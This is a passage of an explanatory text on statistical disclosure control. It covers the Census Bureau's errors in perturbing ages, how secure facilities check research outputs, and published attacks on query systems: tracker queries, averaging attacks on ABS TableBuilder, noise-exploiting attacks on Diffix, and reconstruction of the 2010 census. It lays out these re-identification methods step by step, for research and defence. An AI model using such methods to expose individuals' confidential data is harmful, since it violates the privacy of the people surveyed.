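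A more serious error of this type affected a decade of microdata. The Bureau had changed some people's ages in its public files to disguise them. Alexander, Davern and Stevenson (2010), in *Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the Census PUMS Files*, compared the files with the Bureau's published tables, which come from much larger datasets. Population estimates from a 2000 census file were within 1.5% of the published numbers at each age up to 64. At 65, the file gave an estimate of 895,052 women, while the tables showed 1,079,328. The ACS files for 2003 to 2006 had similar errors. For people aged 65 and 66 in 2006, the tables showed 88 men per 100 women and the public file showed 98, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Sex Ratios in the 2000 through 2006 ACS*.

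Researchers could not fix this by adjusting the totals, because the people with altered ages kept their other answers. In the 2006 file, strangely few 65-year-old women and strangely many 68-year-old women were married. A study of widowhood or retirement by single year of age could easily produce wrong results. Alexander and colleagues recommended treating everyone aged 65 and over as one group, or leaving them out.

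They had alerted the Bureau in 2008. That October it added a note to the census documentation about "some abnormal ratios" of men to women, and said it would not reissue the files because a corrected version would pose a disclosure risk. Anyone with both versions could compare them and might see whose ages the Bureau had altered. The Bureau later found a way around this, and corrected the 2006 ACS file in December 2009 and most of the others about a year later. Almost every age of 65 or over changed, according to *Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the Census PUMS Files*, a note from IPUMS, a project that distributes census microdata. A comparison would therefore no longer single out the people whose ages the Bureau had originally altered.

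According to IPUMS's *Possibly Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the CPS ASEC PUMS Files*, the Bureau never corrected 147 public files of the Current Population Survey, its monthly survey of work and income, because the effect on income and poverty estimates was small. The altered ages were also in the internal files the Bureau used for its own reports.

This may be the error that McKenna describes. The Bureau's note on the corrected 2006 file, *Age Adjustments in the 2006 ACS Single-Year Public Use Microdata Sample*, says the method randomly adjusts ages for a subset of people, which fits her account of noise for some respondents. The Rose Institute's *Errors in Census Data?* attributes the errors to a programming mistake, and in both cases users found the problem. But McKenna describes one product that the Bureau quickly withdrew and repaired in 2010, whereas the age errors affected three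 programmes and the Bureau at first refused to correct them. She doesn't name the product, so the two accounts could describe separate errors, or she may have compressed a long and embarrassing episode into a short one.

In either case, a simple test could have caught the age errors before publication. Alexander and colleagues found them by comparing counts of people by age and sex with the Bureau's own tables. An officer who checks only that a program ran, or that the file is safe enough, could still miss a mistake that makes the data useless.

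### Keeping the reasons secret

Mistakes of this kind are hard to spot from outside the agency. Users can see that a file has grouped ages or topcoded incomes, but an altered age looks like any other age. *Economic Analysis and Statistical Disclosure Limitation* (Abowd and Schmutte, 2015) calls modern protection a "black box" because agencies keep its settings secret. Abowd and Schmutte take the age errors as evidence that releasing data widely helps the Bureau, because outside researchers find its mistakes. In this case, though, researchers had a second set of figures to compare with the first, which they often lack.

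The board has worked largely in private. Under a 2001 staff guide, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Review Board*, disclosure rules and the memos that set them out were confidential unless someone specifically decided otherwise. In 2016 the board's minutes and rulings were on the Bureau's intranet. The board can therefore follow its own precedents, but the public can't see whether it treats similar requests alike. McKenna says most of the forms and guidelines from an overhaul that began in 2016 are available on request.

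The case for secrecy is strongest for the re-identification studies, since a report on which variables identified people would help an attacker with files that are already public. It is much weaker for general rules, many of which the Bureau's own staff have published, including the rounding scheme and the population thresholds. Secrecy can also make published data harder to use. The Bureau would not tell Alexander and colleagues what had caused the age errors, in case the explanation weakened the protection, so they had to work out from the data which analyses were still reliable. A summary of each ruling, with the sensitive settings removed, would have let outsiders check the board's consistency without revealing much.

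### Too many products for one board

In 2000 the board considered about two requests a week in a one-hour meeting, or roughly 100 a year. By 2016 the Bureau was producing thousands of data products a year, according to Wisniewski and Newman. The members could not have examined each one closely, even if reviewing had been their only job.

The Bureau lets some products bypass the board. A disclosure avoidance officer with a special certification can approve a release alone if the data and statistics meet the board's conditions. Microdata never qualify. The 2007 standard took a similar approach, excusing divisions from the checklist if a repeated survey had not changed, or if its tables identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. Monthly and quarterly business statistics needed neither a checklist nor a memo.

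It makes sense to save the board's time for unfamiliar products, but a familiar product can become riskier without changing, because other people publish new data that can be matched to it. For this reason, the standard calls for some review even where it waives the checklist. Repeated publication can also create risk. Holan and colleagues could estimate another agency's withheld wage figures because the same cells appeared every quarter. An officer who reviewed each quarter separately would have no reason to object to any of them.

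Officers also handle most of the results that researchers want to take out of the Research Data Centers. According to McKenna and Haubach, the board must rule on household survey results if a cell contains fewer than 10 people or the geography is more detailed than a state. An officer can also send large or complicated tables to the board. An officer or a designated administrator can approve everything else, and researchers may not take out any numbers without approval.

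## Checking researchers' results before they leave a secure environment

Officers clear results before they leave the Census Bureau's Research Data Centers, a job most other countries call output checking. Researchers in a secure environment can run almost any analysis on the confidential records. Once a result is published, anyone can read it and it can't be recalled, so the review is the last chance to notice that a table exposes someone.

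Many facilities organise their safeguards under a framework called the Five Safes. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, by Preen, Albashir and colleagues, summarises the first four: the facility approves each project (safe projects), trains and authorises the researchers (safe people), blocks unapproved ways of moving data in or out (safe settings), and removes names and unnecessary detail from the records (safe data). Output checking is the fifth safeguard, safe outputs. Because the other four come first, the checker can usually assume that any disclosure would be accidental, although anyone could later read the researchers' published paper.

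The checker has to assume that the researcher is honest, because output checking offers little protection against someone who wants to steal data. They could hide confidential values in the output of a complicated model, and a checker would probably miss them. A facility that fears theft has to rely on vetting researchers and logging what they do.

Facilities differ in how much they check. *Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020), a report for Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, lists Australia, France, Germany and the UK among the countries that checked all results. Denmark checked everything from inexperienced researchers and a random selection from the rest. Sweden, Belgium and the European Central Bank left researchers to apply the written guidance themselves.

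### One request, from the researcher to release

Suppose a researcher is using a regional health survey to study diabetes and work. She wants to take out this invented table:

| | In work | Not in work | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, on insulin | 4 | 23 | 27 |
| Diabetes, not on insulin | 61 | 38 | 99 |
| No diabetes | 1,204 | 310 | 1,514 |

She also wants a regression, an equation that estimates how earnings vary with diabetes, age, sex and other characteristics among the 1,269 people in work. One of its six coefficients is a constant, and each of the others gives the difference in earnings associated with one characteristic when the rest stay the same.

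She saves both results where the facility's staff can find them, adds any information they need, and notifies them. A checker reviews the request and can approve it, reject it or release part of it. In *Setting up output checking processes*, a guide for data services, Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024) recommend that a second person then look at whatever the first has passed. They concede that the second checker may trust the first too much, and that nobody knows whether it would be better for both to check at the same time. If both checkers are satisfied, staff send the files to the researcher's ordinary computer.

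The guide advises checkers to review the statistics rather than a finished paper, and to check only for disclosure risk. If they also correct mistakes in the analysis, researchers may take less care over it. When checkers reject something, they should explain the problem well enough that the researcher won't repeat it, and a phone call often does this better than an email.

In this case the checkers will need very little time for the regression. The 4 will take longer.

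### Why coefficients are usually safe and small counts are not

Facilities save time by classifying statistics as "safe" or "unsafe" according to their mathematical form. They release a safe statistic unless the checker can show a problem, but withhold an unsafe one until the researcher can show that there isn't one.

Regression coefficients are normally safe to release. Each depends on all the records, so a reader can't work back to one person's earnings without already knowing nearly everything about the others. This protection fails if the equation has almost as many coefficients as people, because it can then reproduce each person's earnings almost exactly. Checkers therefore subtract the number of coefficients from the number of people and commonly require a difference of at least 10, and here it is 1,263.

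A regression can also be a table in disguise. Suppose the researcher used only one characteristic, whether a person takes insulin:

predicted earnings = a + b × (1 if on insulin, 0 if not).

The best-fitting a is exactly the average earnings of people who don't take insulin, and a + b is the average for those who do. If only one working person took insulin, a + b would be that person's earnings. The same happens whenever a regression uses only categories and includes every combination of them, which is the exception Green, Ritchie and Smith make for coefficients.

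Counts, averages and maxima need inspection. A small count may point to someone recognisable, and a reader can subtract one average from another, as with the baker's wage. A maximum is worse, because it is one person's actual value. Green, Ritchie and Smith describe a survey in which the highest salary is €25,000 among people aged 18 to 23 and €35,000 among those aged 18 to 24. A reader can tell that a 24-year-old in the survey earns €35,000.

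The sorting has since become finer. According to *Quantitative Data*, an overview for practitioners, specialists had identified 14 classes of statistics by July 2025 and fully described 12 of them. Everything in a class has the same risks and needs the same checks. A pie chart, for instance, is in the same class as tables of counts. The scheme covers nearly all ordinary statistics, but checks on trained AI models are still new, according to *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026).

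### What to do with the 4

The count of 4 includes no names, and it may well be harmless. Green, Ritchie and Smith see little support for the idea that a single person in a cell, or an empty cell, always exposes something confidential. Agencies still treat low counts as unsafe, partly because researchers can usually accept the restriction and partly because even a harmless low count can look like a breach and damage the agency's reputation.

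Under rules-based checking, the decision depends only on the threshold. A minimum count of three would allow the 4, but a minimum of ten would mean returning the table to the researcher. UK LLC, a British research facility, rejects any count below 10, including zero, and asks the researcher to resubmit, according to its *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, updated in January 2026. If she blanked only the 4, readers could recover it by subtracting 23 from 27. She could merge the two diabetes rows, which would give 65 people in work and 61 not, but this would hide her main finding that hardly anyone on insulin has a job.

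Principles-based checking also starts from a threshold, commonly 10, but treats it as a rule of thumb. Alves and Ritchie (2019), in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, give three conditions for an exception: the result must not be disclosive, it must be important to the research, and the researcher must ask for exceptions only rarely. Our researcher could argue that the region has two million inhabitants, that nobody knows who took part in the survey, and that her paper is about these four people and the 23 others on insulin. A checker could reasonably agree. If the table described the patients of one small-town clinic, the same checker could refuse it, even if the count were 12.

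A fixed rule cannot make that distinction, so it releases some dangerous results and blocks some harmless ones. Alves and Ritchie illustrate the first error with invented tables. In one, 90% of 20 men with diabetes lack a genetic marker. The group meets a threshold of three or ten, but a reader can work out that two of the men have the marker. In another, all 20 men with diabetes are overweight or obese, which is a group attribute disclosure that no threshold would catch.

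A ban on zeros would catch the second table, but it would also block a table showing that no 16-year-olds have university degrees, which everyone already knows. Researchers can also get around the ban unintentionally. Green, Ritchie and Smith point out that a checker who would stop "0% of this group had a college education" might easily pass a sentence saying that 37% left school with no qualifications and 63% with school qualifications but nothing higher. Facilities can try to write better rules, but Alves and Ritchie describe a threshold rule that grew from 17 words to 47 and then needed a specialist to interpret it.

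Their main argument for principles is that a fixed threshold has to be high enough to protect people and low enough to let useful results out. If researchers can ask for exceptions, the threshold only has to protect people, so the facility can set it much higher. This is persuasive as long as exceptions stay rare and checkers are willing to refuse them.

Principles-based checking has its own errors, which come from the people who apply it. Two checkers may disagree about the same table, and a researcher can't be sure in advance what they will decide. Green, Kendal and colleagues also warn that checkers can have an incentive to overprotect results, which annoys researchers and deprives the public of useful findings.

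In practice, rules-based and principles-based systems differ less than their names suggest. According to Alves and Ritchie, almost no rules-based facility applies its rules strictly, and most make informal exceptions. They think this combines the disadvantages of both systems, because every checker needs the skill to judge exceptions that don't officially exist, and nobody has permission to stop a dangerous result that meets the rules. A 2016 survey of 12 research centres found them evenly split between rules and principles. By 2020 most European centres described themselves as principles-based, and *Quantitative Data* now says the same of every major British facility in social science and public health outside Northern Ireland. But UK LLC bans all counts below 10, which suggests that researchers can't always predict from the label how a facility will treat their tables.

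### Whether judgement costs too much

Agencies that prefer fixed rules usually give cost as the reason. Someone with little training can compare a count with a threshold, whereas a negotiation takes up the time of a statistician. Alves and Ritchie reply with a scheme from factory management, where planners separate routine orders from unusual ones. They divide researchers' results into four types:

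| Type | Share of results | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runners | 80–90% | Regression coefficients, simple tables with large counts | A quick check by junior staff or software |
| Repeaters | 10–20% | Graphs, tables with counts below the threshold | A checker who understands the data |
| Strangers | 1–2% | A kind of statistic the facility has not seen before | A statistician, who also writes a guideline for next time |
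| Aliens | No figure | Individual records, quotations from interviews | A decision on whether the facility should release such things at all |

Our researcher's regression is a runner and her table is a repeater. Most results need no negotiation, so the facility can reserve its experts' time for the few that do. Researchers also know best which results matter to them, and if they understand the checks, they can drop or fix a risky table before anyone else sees it. The UK Office for National Statistics (ONS), which developed the principles-based approach, used to clear the easiest requests first and told researchers so during their training.

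In 2010 the ONS facility handled about 2,000 requests with the equivalent of less than one full-time checker, according to Alves and Ritchie. They add that it released more results at lower staff cost than comparable European facilities, but they base this on conversations and presentations. They also acknowledge that a strict system can be very cheap, citing a Norwegian one that automates every decision. The evidence shows that a facility can afford to use judgement, but not that judgement costs less than rules. The shares in the table are only rough indications.

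Training is the main expense. UK courses for researchers and checkers reach around 2,000 people a year, according to *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, a 2023 project report by Smith, Albashir and colleagues. In the 2016 survey, eight of the 11 centres that answered the question taught researchers to check their results for disclosure, but most required no refresher course. The Dutch facility asks users a question about security or disclosure control when they log in, and delays them if they get it wrong.

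When one facility failed to train its new checkers, the quality of its checks and the share of requests it cleared both fell immediately.

### How well people do the checking

Most of the available figures come from the ONS facility. At its peak it received 2,500 requests a year, or about ten per working day, and a typical request contained several regressions and a couple of tables. One checker was on duty each day. By one account, the checker generally finished in half an hour, which would be three minutes per request. But Alves and Ritchie report that checkers spent two to three hours on their allotted day, or 15 to 22 minutes per request at the 2010 volume. Three minutes is enough to confirm that counts are large but hardly enough to think about what a reader could combine them with.

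Staff believed they refused about 5% of requests, though they kept no figures. Over seven years they trained more than 800 researchers and asked fewer than five to repeat the course. About twenty people worked as checkers during that time, and periodic comparisons found small differences between them that had no practical effect on the outcome. Some researchers thought one checker was softer than the others, but even that person's approvals stayed well within the safety margin. Once, five checkers, including that person, gave independent opinions on a researcher's results, and all five agreed.

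This evidence is encouraging but thin, and it comes from supporters of the system. Checkers can also agree and still be wrong, because five people who took the same course may overlook the same thing. None of these accounts gives the share of disclosive results that checkers let through or of harmless ones that they refuse. In 2024, Green, Kendal and colleagues found little evidence or agreement on what facilities should measure. They list the number of problems that one checker misses and another catches, but only as an idea from a workshop. Supporters of principles-based checking have suggested that specialists try to extract confidential facts from genuine and fake results, or that facilities audit one another. Slipping results with known faults into the ordinary queue would be an easy way to find out how many get through.

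Most known failures are procedural mistakes. Some British facilities used to release intermediate results for researchers to work on at home, provided they got a second clearance before publication. Green, Kendal and colleagues say most people complied, but researchers regularly presented uncleared final results in public by mistake. A 2015 review of the field reported no known case of an academic deliberately breaching confidentiality. These reports are only partly reassuring, because someone who recognises a neighbour in a published table has no reason to tell the facility.

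Delay is easier to observe. Smith and colleagues report that checking can take more than ten days at some of the busier facilities.

### Software that checks results as they appear

SACRO is free software that automates the routine part of checking. A researcher puts "acro" in front of the usual command for a table or regression, and the program produces the result and tests it while it still has access to the underlying records. It can therefore detect problems that a checker can't see in the finished table, such as one firm accounting for most of a total.

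The 4 in our researcher's table fails because the default minimum is 10. The program immediately shows her which cell failed and why. She can redesign the table, have the program blank the cell, or ask for an exception and give a reason. The regression passes because 1,263 is above the minimum of 10. When she has finished, the program saves the results she wants to take out, along with the tests and her comments. The checker opens them in a viewer that highlights problem cells in red, then approves or rejects each result.

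Preen and colleagues emphasise that a "pass" means only that a result has met the minimum checks staff would otherwise do by hand, not that it is safe. The program can't determine whether a small count is harmless in context or whether a researcher's reason for an exception is sound. For example, the sample request in their paper reads "Trust me, I'm a professor!", which a checker should probably reject. In the ONS's experience, seniority did not guarantee good practice, and junior staff often adopted it more readily.

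The program also checks each result alone, so it does not detect differencing. Detecting differencing is the hardest part to automate. A facility with 1,000 earlier results would have to compare a new one with each of them, then with 499,500 pairs and over 166 million sets of three. It still couldn't check the new result against future releases. Facilities therefore choose a manageable set to compare, such as recent results by the same researcher. Smith and colleagues call the problem a major headache for every facility, with no satisfactory solution. A human checker can't solve it either, but may remember a recent table that should be compared with the new one.

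There is little published evaluation of SACRO. The Grampian Data Safe Haven, a Scottish facility that helped to test the software, ran it on past projects and compared its results with the original human checks. Staff concluded that it was as accurate as a human checker, and planned to use it for the first check. Their account, published in the developers' own report, doesn't include the number of results they tested or how often the software and the checkers disagreed. This kind of comparison also takes human decisions as the standard, so it can't reveal what the humans missed. The better argument for SACRO is that computers are more reliable than people at counting and at applying dominance rules, which researchers and checkers often skip. According to *Quantitative Data*, by July 2025 all the UK's secure facilities for social science, and most of those for public health, planned to adopt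 it.

In 2023, France's secure data centre, CASD, introduced a checking system that uses machine learning, according to *An Efficient Semi-automated Data Export Checking System to Avoid Confidential Data Leakage* (2025). The system uses supervised learning, which means it learns from labelled examples. Hansen and Rigaud (2025), who work at CASD, stress that people must be able to read the files it flags and review them when necessary. Public trials of language models as checkers of research results seem to be rare or nonexistent. A trial that took checkers' past decisions as the right answers would have the same weakness as the Grampian test, and a model that learned from those decisions could pick up the checkers' oversights along with their skill.

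## Automatic query systems: refusals that leak and noise that averages out

Checking by hand is slow, and no agency could employ enough checkers to serve everyone who wants a figure from the census. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have tried to replace the checker with software. In an automatic query system, the records stay on the agency's server, users ask for statistics about any group they define, and the software answers or refuses at once. The users may be strangers, so the designers can't assume they are honest, as a checker in a secure research environment usually can. The designers also have to deal with differencing, which no secure research environment has solved.

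### Getting round a minimum count

The simplest rule is to refuse any question about fewer than k people. The software must also refuse questions about nearly everyone, because a user could subtract the answer from the total for all records. In *The Tracker*, Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) showed that these two limits together protect very little.

Their example is an invented university college with 12 people, where the software answers questions only about groups of 2 to 10. A user knows that Dodd is a woman and a professor of computer science, and wants to find out her salary. The software would refuse a direct question, because it covers only one person. But it allows all of these:

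| Group | People | Total salaries |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |
| Men, plus any female computer science professor | 8 | $119,000 |
| Women, plus any female computer science professor | 5 | $90,000 |

The whole college, men and women together, has 12 people earning a total of $194,000. The two longer questions also cover everyone, but they count Dodd twice, once with the men and once with the women, so their answers add up to 13 people and $209,000. The difference shows that the college has exactly one female computer science professor, and that she earns $15,000.

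Subtracting one group of women from another would have been quicker in this case. The advantage of the longer method is that the same split between men and women works for any target. Denning and colleagues call a group that can be used in this way a general tracker. If the database has n records, any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members will do. For a count or a sum q, and any group C that is too small to ask about,

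q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T).

The software allows every question on the right, because adding fewer than k people to T, or to everyone outside T, never pushes the group over the upper limit of n − k.

Raising the threshold k helps little. General trackers are possible until k exceeds a quarter of the records, so to block them in a database of a million people, the software would have to refuse every question about fewer than 250,000. Even then, a method that uses two overlapping groups works until k exceeds a third of the records. Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues cite Jan Schlörer's result that if all the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups are trackers, so a user can find one by guessing. They conclude that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics without making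 it secure.

### When a refusal is an answer

A tracker works because the software checks each question separately. Under query auditing, the software keeps a log and refuses a question if the answer, combined with earlier ones, would disclose someone's value. Vitaly Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, distinguish offline auditing, which looks for disclosures after the fact, from online auditing, which has to prevent them.

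Online auditing has a less obvious flaw, which is that its refusals can reveal confidential values. Suppose three people have the confidential values a, b and c. A user who has been told that the highest of the three is 9 now asks for the highest of a and b. If the answer is 9, the software can give it, since the user still won't know which of the two people has the 9. If the answer is lower, giving it would reveal that c is 9, so the software refuses. But because it refuses only when c is 9, a user who knows how the software works can learn c from the refusal. A chatbot that declines to answer only when there is something to hide has the same flaw.

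As a remedy, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005) that the software must decide whether to refuse without looking at the true answer. It uses only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, and refuses if any answer consistent with them would disclose a value. In the example, an answer below 9 would disclose c, so the software refuses whatever the true values are. The user learns nothing from the refusal because they could have predicted it.

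The software also withholds harmless answers. If each of the three people is equally likely to have the highest value, the true answer is 9 two times out of three, and giving it would have disclosed nobody's value. The order of the questions matters too. If nobody had asked about all three people, the software could have answered the question about a and b. The log has to cover every user because two people could pool their answers, so one person's question can block another's. How often the software refuses depends on the kind of statistic, however. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues found in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (2006) that software auditing sums over a large database would need to refuse few questions.

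### How TableBuilder hides a count

Instead of refusing, the software can give answers that are slightly wrong. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) has done this since August 2009 with TableBuilder, an online tool that lets users design their own tables of census counts. Adding new random noise to every answer would not work, because users could request the same table a hundred times and average out the noise.

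*A Method for Confidentialising User-Defined Tables* (Marley and Leaver, 2011) describes the bureau's solution. Every record has a permanent random number. When a user requests a table, the software combines the random numbers of everyone in a cell into a key. It uses the key and the true count to look up a small whole number in a fixed table, then adds that number to the count. The same group of people therefore always gets the same noise, however the user words the query. The noise averages zero and stays within a fixed bound, which the bureau doesn't publish. Small counts become zeros, so a user who sees a zero can't tell whether the cell is really empty.

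According to the ABS's user guide, *Confidentiality and relative standard error* (2021), the software applies separate noise to each true total instead of summing the adjusted cells, whose errors could accumulate. This makes totals more accurate but also vulnerable to averaging.

### Averaging the noise away

Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, got new noise by asking about different groups whose true counts add up to the same number. Asghar's blog post *Averaging Attacks on TableBuilder* illustrates this with an invented suburb of 301 men in seven age groups. Three of the men are in their seventies, and the tool shows that count as zero.

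The attacker first asks for the number of men under 60 and the number aged 60 or over. The true answers add up to 301, but the system adds noise to each. The attacker then splits the men at 50 instead, which changes the noise but not the true sum. There are 63 ways to divide the seven age groups into two sets. The attacker skips any split in which one side is too small to get an answer, and averages the sums from the rest to remove most of the noise. Repeating the process without the men in their seventies gives 298, so subtraction shows that there are three men in that group, although the system reported zero.

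The attacker needs more splits when the noise is larger. If the noise is equally likely to be any whole number from −2 to 2, the sum of two noisy totals has a standard deviation, or typical error, of 2. Averaging over k splits reduces this to 2/√k. With 200 splits it is about 0.14, and rounding the average to the nearest whole number gives the true count 99.96% of the time.

For ethical reasons, Asghar and Kaafar tested their attack on synthetic data rather than the real census. Their interface imitated TableBuilder, adding noise of up to 2 and suppressing all counts of 4 or below. With 400 queries for each value of one characteristic, they recovered all 107 counts exactly. These included six suppressed counts, which they could tell apart from the 56 true zeros. They also tried the attack on ages in an extract from 1994 US census data. With noise of up to 5 and 500 queries per age, they recovered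 93% of the counts.

Users could also work out the secret bound. A user asks for the number of men, women and people in total in some group, then subtracts the total from the sum of the other two. The true counts cancel out, leaving only the combined noise from the three answers, which can't exceed three times the bound. After enough groups, the largest discrepancy reveals the bound. If the bound is 5, about 200 requests give an over 95% chance of finding it.

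Raising the bound only delays the attack. The noise has to grow with the square root of the number of queries to prevent it, so four times as many queries require twice as much noise. A system that allows unlimited queries with fixed noise will eventually fail, consistent with the 2003 result that enough answers reveal the records if the answers are sufficiently accurate.

### The bureau's response

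When Asghar and Kaafar reported the problem, the bureau acknowledged that it affected TableBuilder. It told them it would limit each user's queries, give unregistered users less detail and monitor the logs. In February 2019 a spokesperson said that the bureau had worked with the researchers since early 2017 and had already acted, and that there was no evidence that anyone's privacy had been compromised, according to iTnews' *Algorithm flaw meant Census responses could be identified*.

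The bureau soon took a harsher tone, calling the academics' claims "incorrect and alarmist" in *Response to criticism of ABS TableBuilder tool* (2019). It said that nobody could reconstruct the entire census database through TableBuilder because the tool didn't contain all of it, and that the academics had ignored safeguards such as registration and monitoring. In a letter it published in April, *ABS response to TableBuilder article* (2019), the bureau added that it had not told the academics about all its safeguards.

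The bureau had a point, because the researchers had not tested the live tool and someone who sends hundreds of closely related queries ought to stand out in the logs. But Asghar and Kaafar point out that an attacker could spread these queries among ordinary ones, and recognising a harmful combination can be computationally infeasible. A cap on queries would have to be so low to protect individual counts reliably that it would leave little room for ordinary research. In the test on US ages, 100 queries per age were enough to recover 93% of the counts when the noise was at most 2.

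Bailie and Chien (2019), in *ABS Perturbation Methodology Through the Lens of Differential Privacy*, report the bureau's own tests, which found that an attacker had no more than a 0.4% chance of working out a cell with a true count of one. That figure is for an attack that uses the arithmetic within a single table, so it is little guide to the risk from averaging over hundreds of tables. Bailie and Chien, who both worked for the bureau, count the secrecy of the noise bound as a defence, although they accept that an attacker could in theory discover it. They also acknowledge that TableBuilder does not satisfy differential privacy once users can ask many questions.

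In 2021 the bureau was still adding separate noise to totals, so protection against averaging must have come mainly from other safeguards, which outsiders can't fully assess. *On the Connection Between the ABS Perturbation Methodology and Differential Privacy* (Sadeghi and Chien, 2024) lists very large numbers of possible queries as an unsolved problem.

### Diffix and noise that depends on the data

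The company Aircloak and researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems made a bolder promise with Diffix, a commercial query system. They said it could answer unlimited questions with little noise and that its output would count as anonymous under EU data protection rules. *Diffix-Birch* (2018), a technical description of one version, explains that every condition in a question, such as "age is 37", adds two kinds of noise. Static noise depends only on the condition, so repeating the question doesn't average it out. Dynamic noise also depends on which people match the whole question, and is meant to prevent differencing.

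In *When the Signal is in the Noise*, Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018) attacked the system using its dynamic noise, which can reveal whether a person is in a group because it changes whenever one person joins or leaves. Suppose an attacker knows that Bob is the only 37-year-old man in his postcode and wants to find out whether he has HIV. The attacker asks how many 37-year-olds in the postcode don't have HIV, then asks the same question with men excluded. If Bob has HIV, both questions match the same people, because he is in neither group. If he doesn't, only the first group includes him.

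One pair of noisy answers isn't enough to tell whether Bob is in only one of the two groups. The attacker therefore repeats the pair with redundant conditions, such as "age is not 15", which exclude nobody but add new noise. If both questions match the same people, each redundant condition adds the same noise to both answers, so the gap between them stays the same, whereas if Bob is in only one group, the gap changes from pair to pair.

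The researchers built their own copy of Diffix's counting mechanism from its published description and tried the attack on four datasets. They correctly inferred a yes-or-no secret for 87% to 97% of the people they targeted, with a median of 304 queries per person. Another version of the attack needed at most 32 queries but could target only 55% of people, and about 92% of its inferences were correct. The attacker had to know a lot about each person, from 6 details in one dataset to 40 in another. The attack worked equally well when the researchers replaced the secret in one dataset with random values, so it wasn't simply predicting the secret from those details.

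Diffix's developers acknowledged an early version of the attack but called it impractical because the datasets they had analysed rarely met its assumptions. Gadotti and colleagues then developed the version with redundant conditions, which automatically checks whether a person is vulnerable. In October 2018 other researchers disclosed two more attacks, one to test whether someone is in the data and one to reconstruct records.

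Finding such attacks used to require specialists. *QuerySnout* (2022) describes a program that searches for them automatically. It tries sets of questions, trains a rule to predict the secret from the answers, and keeps modifying the questions to make the predictions more accurate. *QueryCheetah* (Stevanoski, Cretu and de Montjoye, 2024) describes a program that finds stronger attacks 18 times faster than the previous best automated method and can get around improvised defences. Developers can use such programs to test a system before launch, but attackers can use them too.

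### What to keep secret

The random numbers attached to TableBuilder's records must stay secret, because an attacker who had them could begin to work out the noise. Asghar's post cites Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should remain secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Those random numbers are TableBuilder's key. There is less reason to hide the noise bound, because a determined user can measure it, and hiding it leaves honest analysts guessing how wrong their figures might be.

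Secret monitoring is harder to evade because attackers don't know what triggers an alarm. But outsiders then have to trust the agency's claim that the alarm works.

The results of open testing go out of date, as do the results of agencies' attacks on their own products. Even so, researchers found serious weaknesses in both TableBuilder and Diffix because the designers had published enough detail to examine. Dorothy Denning, one of the inventors of the general tracker, made a similar case for studying attacks. She wrote that most protections proposed at the time were easy to get around or impractical, but that nobody could build better ones without understanding the threat.

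An agency can publish its method and still control access. Gadotti and colleagues recommend requiring users to log in, monitoring their queries, restricting the kinds of questions they can ask, and slowing down or charging for suspicious ones. Since 2021 the ABS has invited outsiders to report flaws in its systems, without payment, under its policy on *Security vulnerability disclosure*. It could also let independent researchers run an averaging attack against a copy of TableBuilder filled with invented records, with the real monitoring switched on. If it then published whether the monitoring detected the attack, the public would have better evidence than the bureau's assurances, and the bureau would not have to reveal what sets off the alarms.

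## The reconstruction of the 2010 Census

The attacks on TableBuilder and Diffix depended on software that would keep answering questions. Published census tables carry a similar risk, even though the agency chooses the questions and answers them only once, because each count is an answer to a question about a group of people. The US Census Bureau published about 150 billion counts from the 2010 census, and its own researchers later used a small part of them to rebuild a record for every person counted. The result became the Bureau's main justification for adopting differential privacy in 2020, and critics still dispute how much it proves.

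### Too many answers that are too accurate

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that answers to enough questions about a database reveal nearly all of it, even if every answer is slightly wrong. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the proof. Suppose 100 people each have a yes-or-no secret, such as whether they have been in prison. An attacker knows who the 100 people are and asks how many in each possible group of them have been in prison. Each answer may be wrong by up to 5. The attacker then looks for any list of 100 yeses and noes that fits all the answers to within 5. At least one exists, because the true list fits.

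Any list the attacker finds contains at most 20 mistakes. Suppose it had a no for 11 people whose true answer is yes. One of the questions was about exactly those 11 people, and its answer must have been at least 6. The list gives a count of zero, which is too far from that answer, so the attacker would have rejected it. A list that fits can therefore have at most 10 false noes and, by the same reasoning, at most 10 false yeses, so the attacker gets at least 80 of the 100 secrets right.

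Nobody could carry out this version, because the number of possible groups has 31 digits. Dinur and Nissim also found a practical version, in which the number of questions only has to grow in proportion to the number of people. The attacker chooses the questions at random and finds the list by linear programming. The practical attack requires more accurate answers, with errors much smaller than the square root of the number of people. For a database of a million people, the errors must be well under 1,000.

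Census tables are not random questions, however, and some kinds of table reveal less. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) adds that many different databases may fit the same published figures. The theorem therefore showed only that the census might be vulnerable, and someone still had to attempt a reconstruction. The Bureau had published a worrying number of statistics, roughly 100 for each of the about 1.5 billion separate facts it collected in 2010, although many were zeros in empty tables.

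### From three ages to a whole block

*Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale, 2018) works through an invented census block. The agency reports that three men live there, with a median age of 30 and a mean age of 44. Without the median and mean, there would be about 318,000 possible sets of ages. The median fixes the middle man's age at 30. The mean implies that the three ages add up to 132, so the youngest and oldest add up to 102. The youngest is at most 30, so if he is at least 1, only 30 possibilities remain, from 1, 30 and 101 to 30, 30 and 72.

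Other figures for the same block eliminate the rest. The block has seven residents, and the agency also publishes the number, median age and mean age of the women, the Black residents, the white residents, the married adults and the Black women. It withholds every figure based on one or two people, along with others that would let readers work out those figures by subtraction. Garfinkel and colleagues turned the published figures and these rules into equations and gave them to a free program. The program took about two seconds on a 2013 laptop to find the only seven people who fit, including three men aged 18, 30 and 84.

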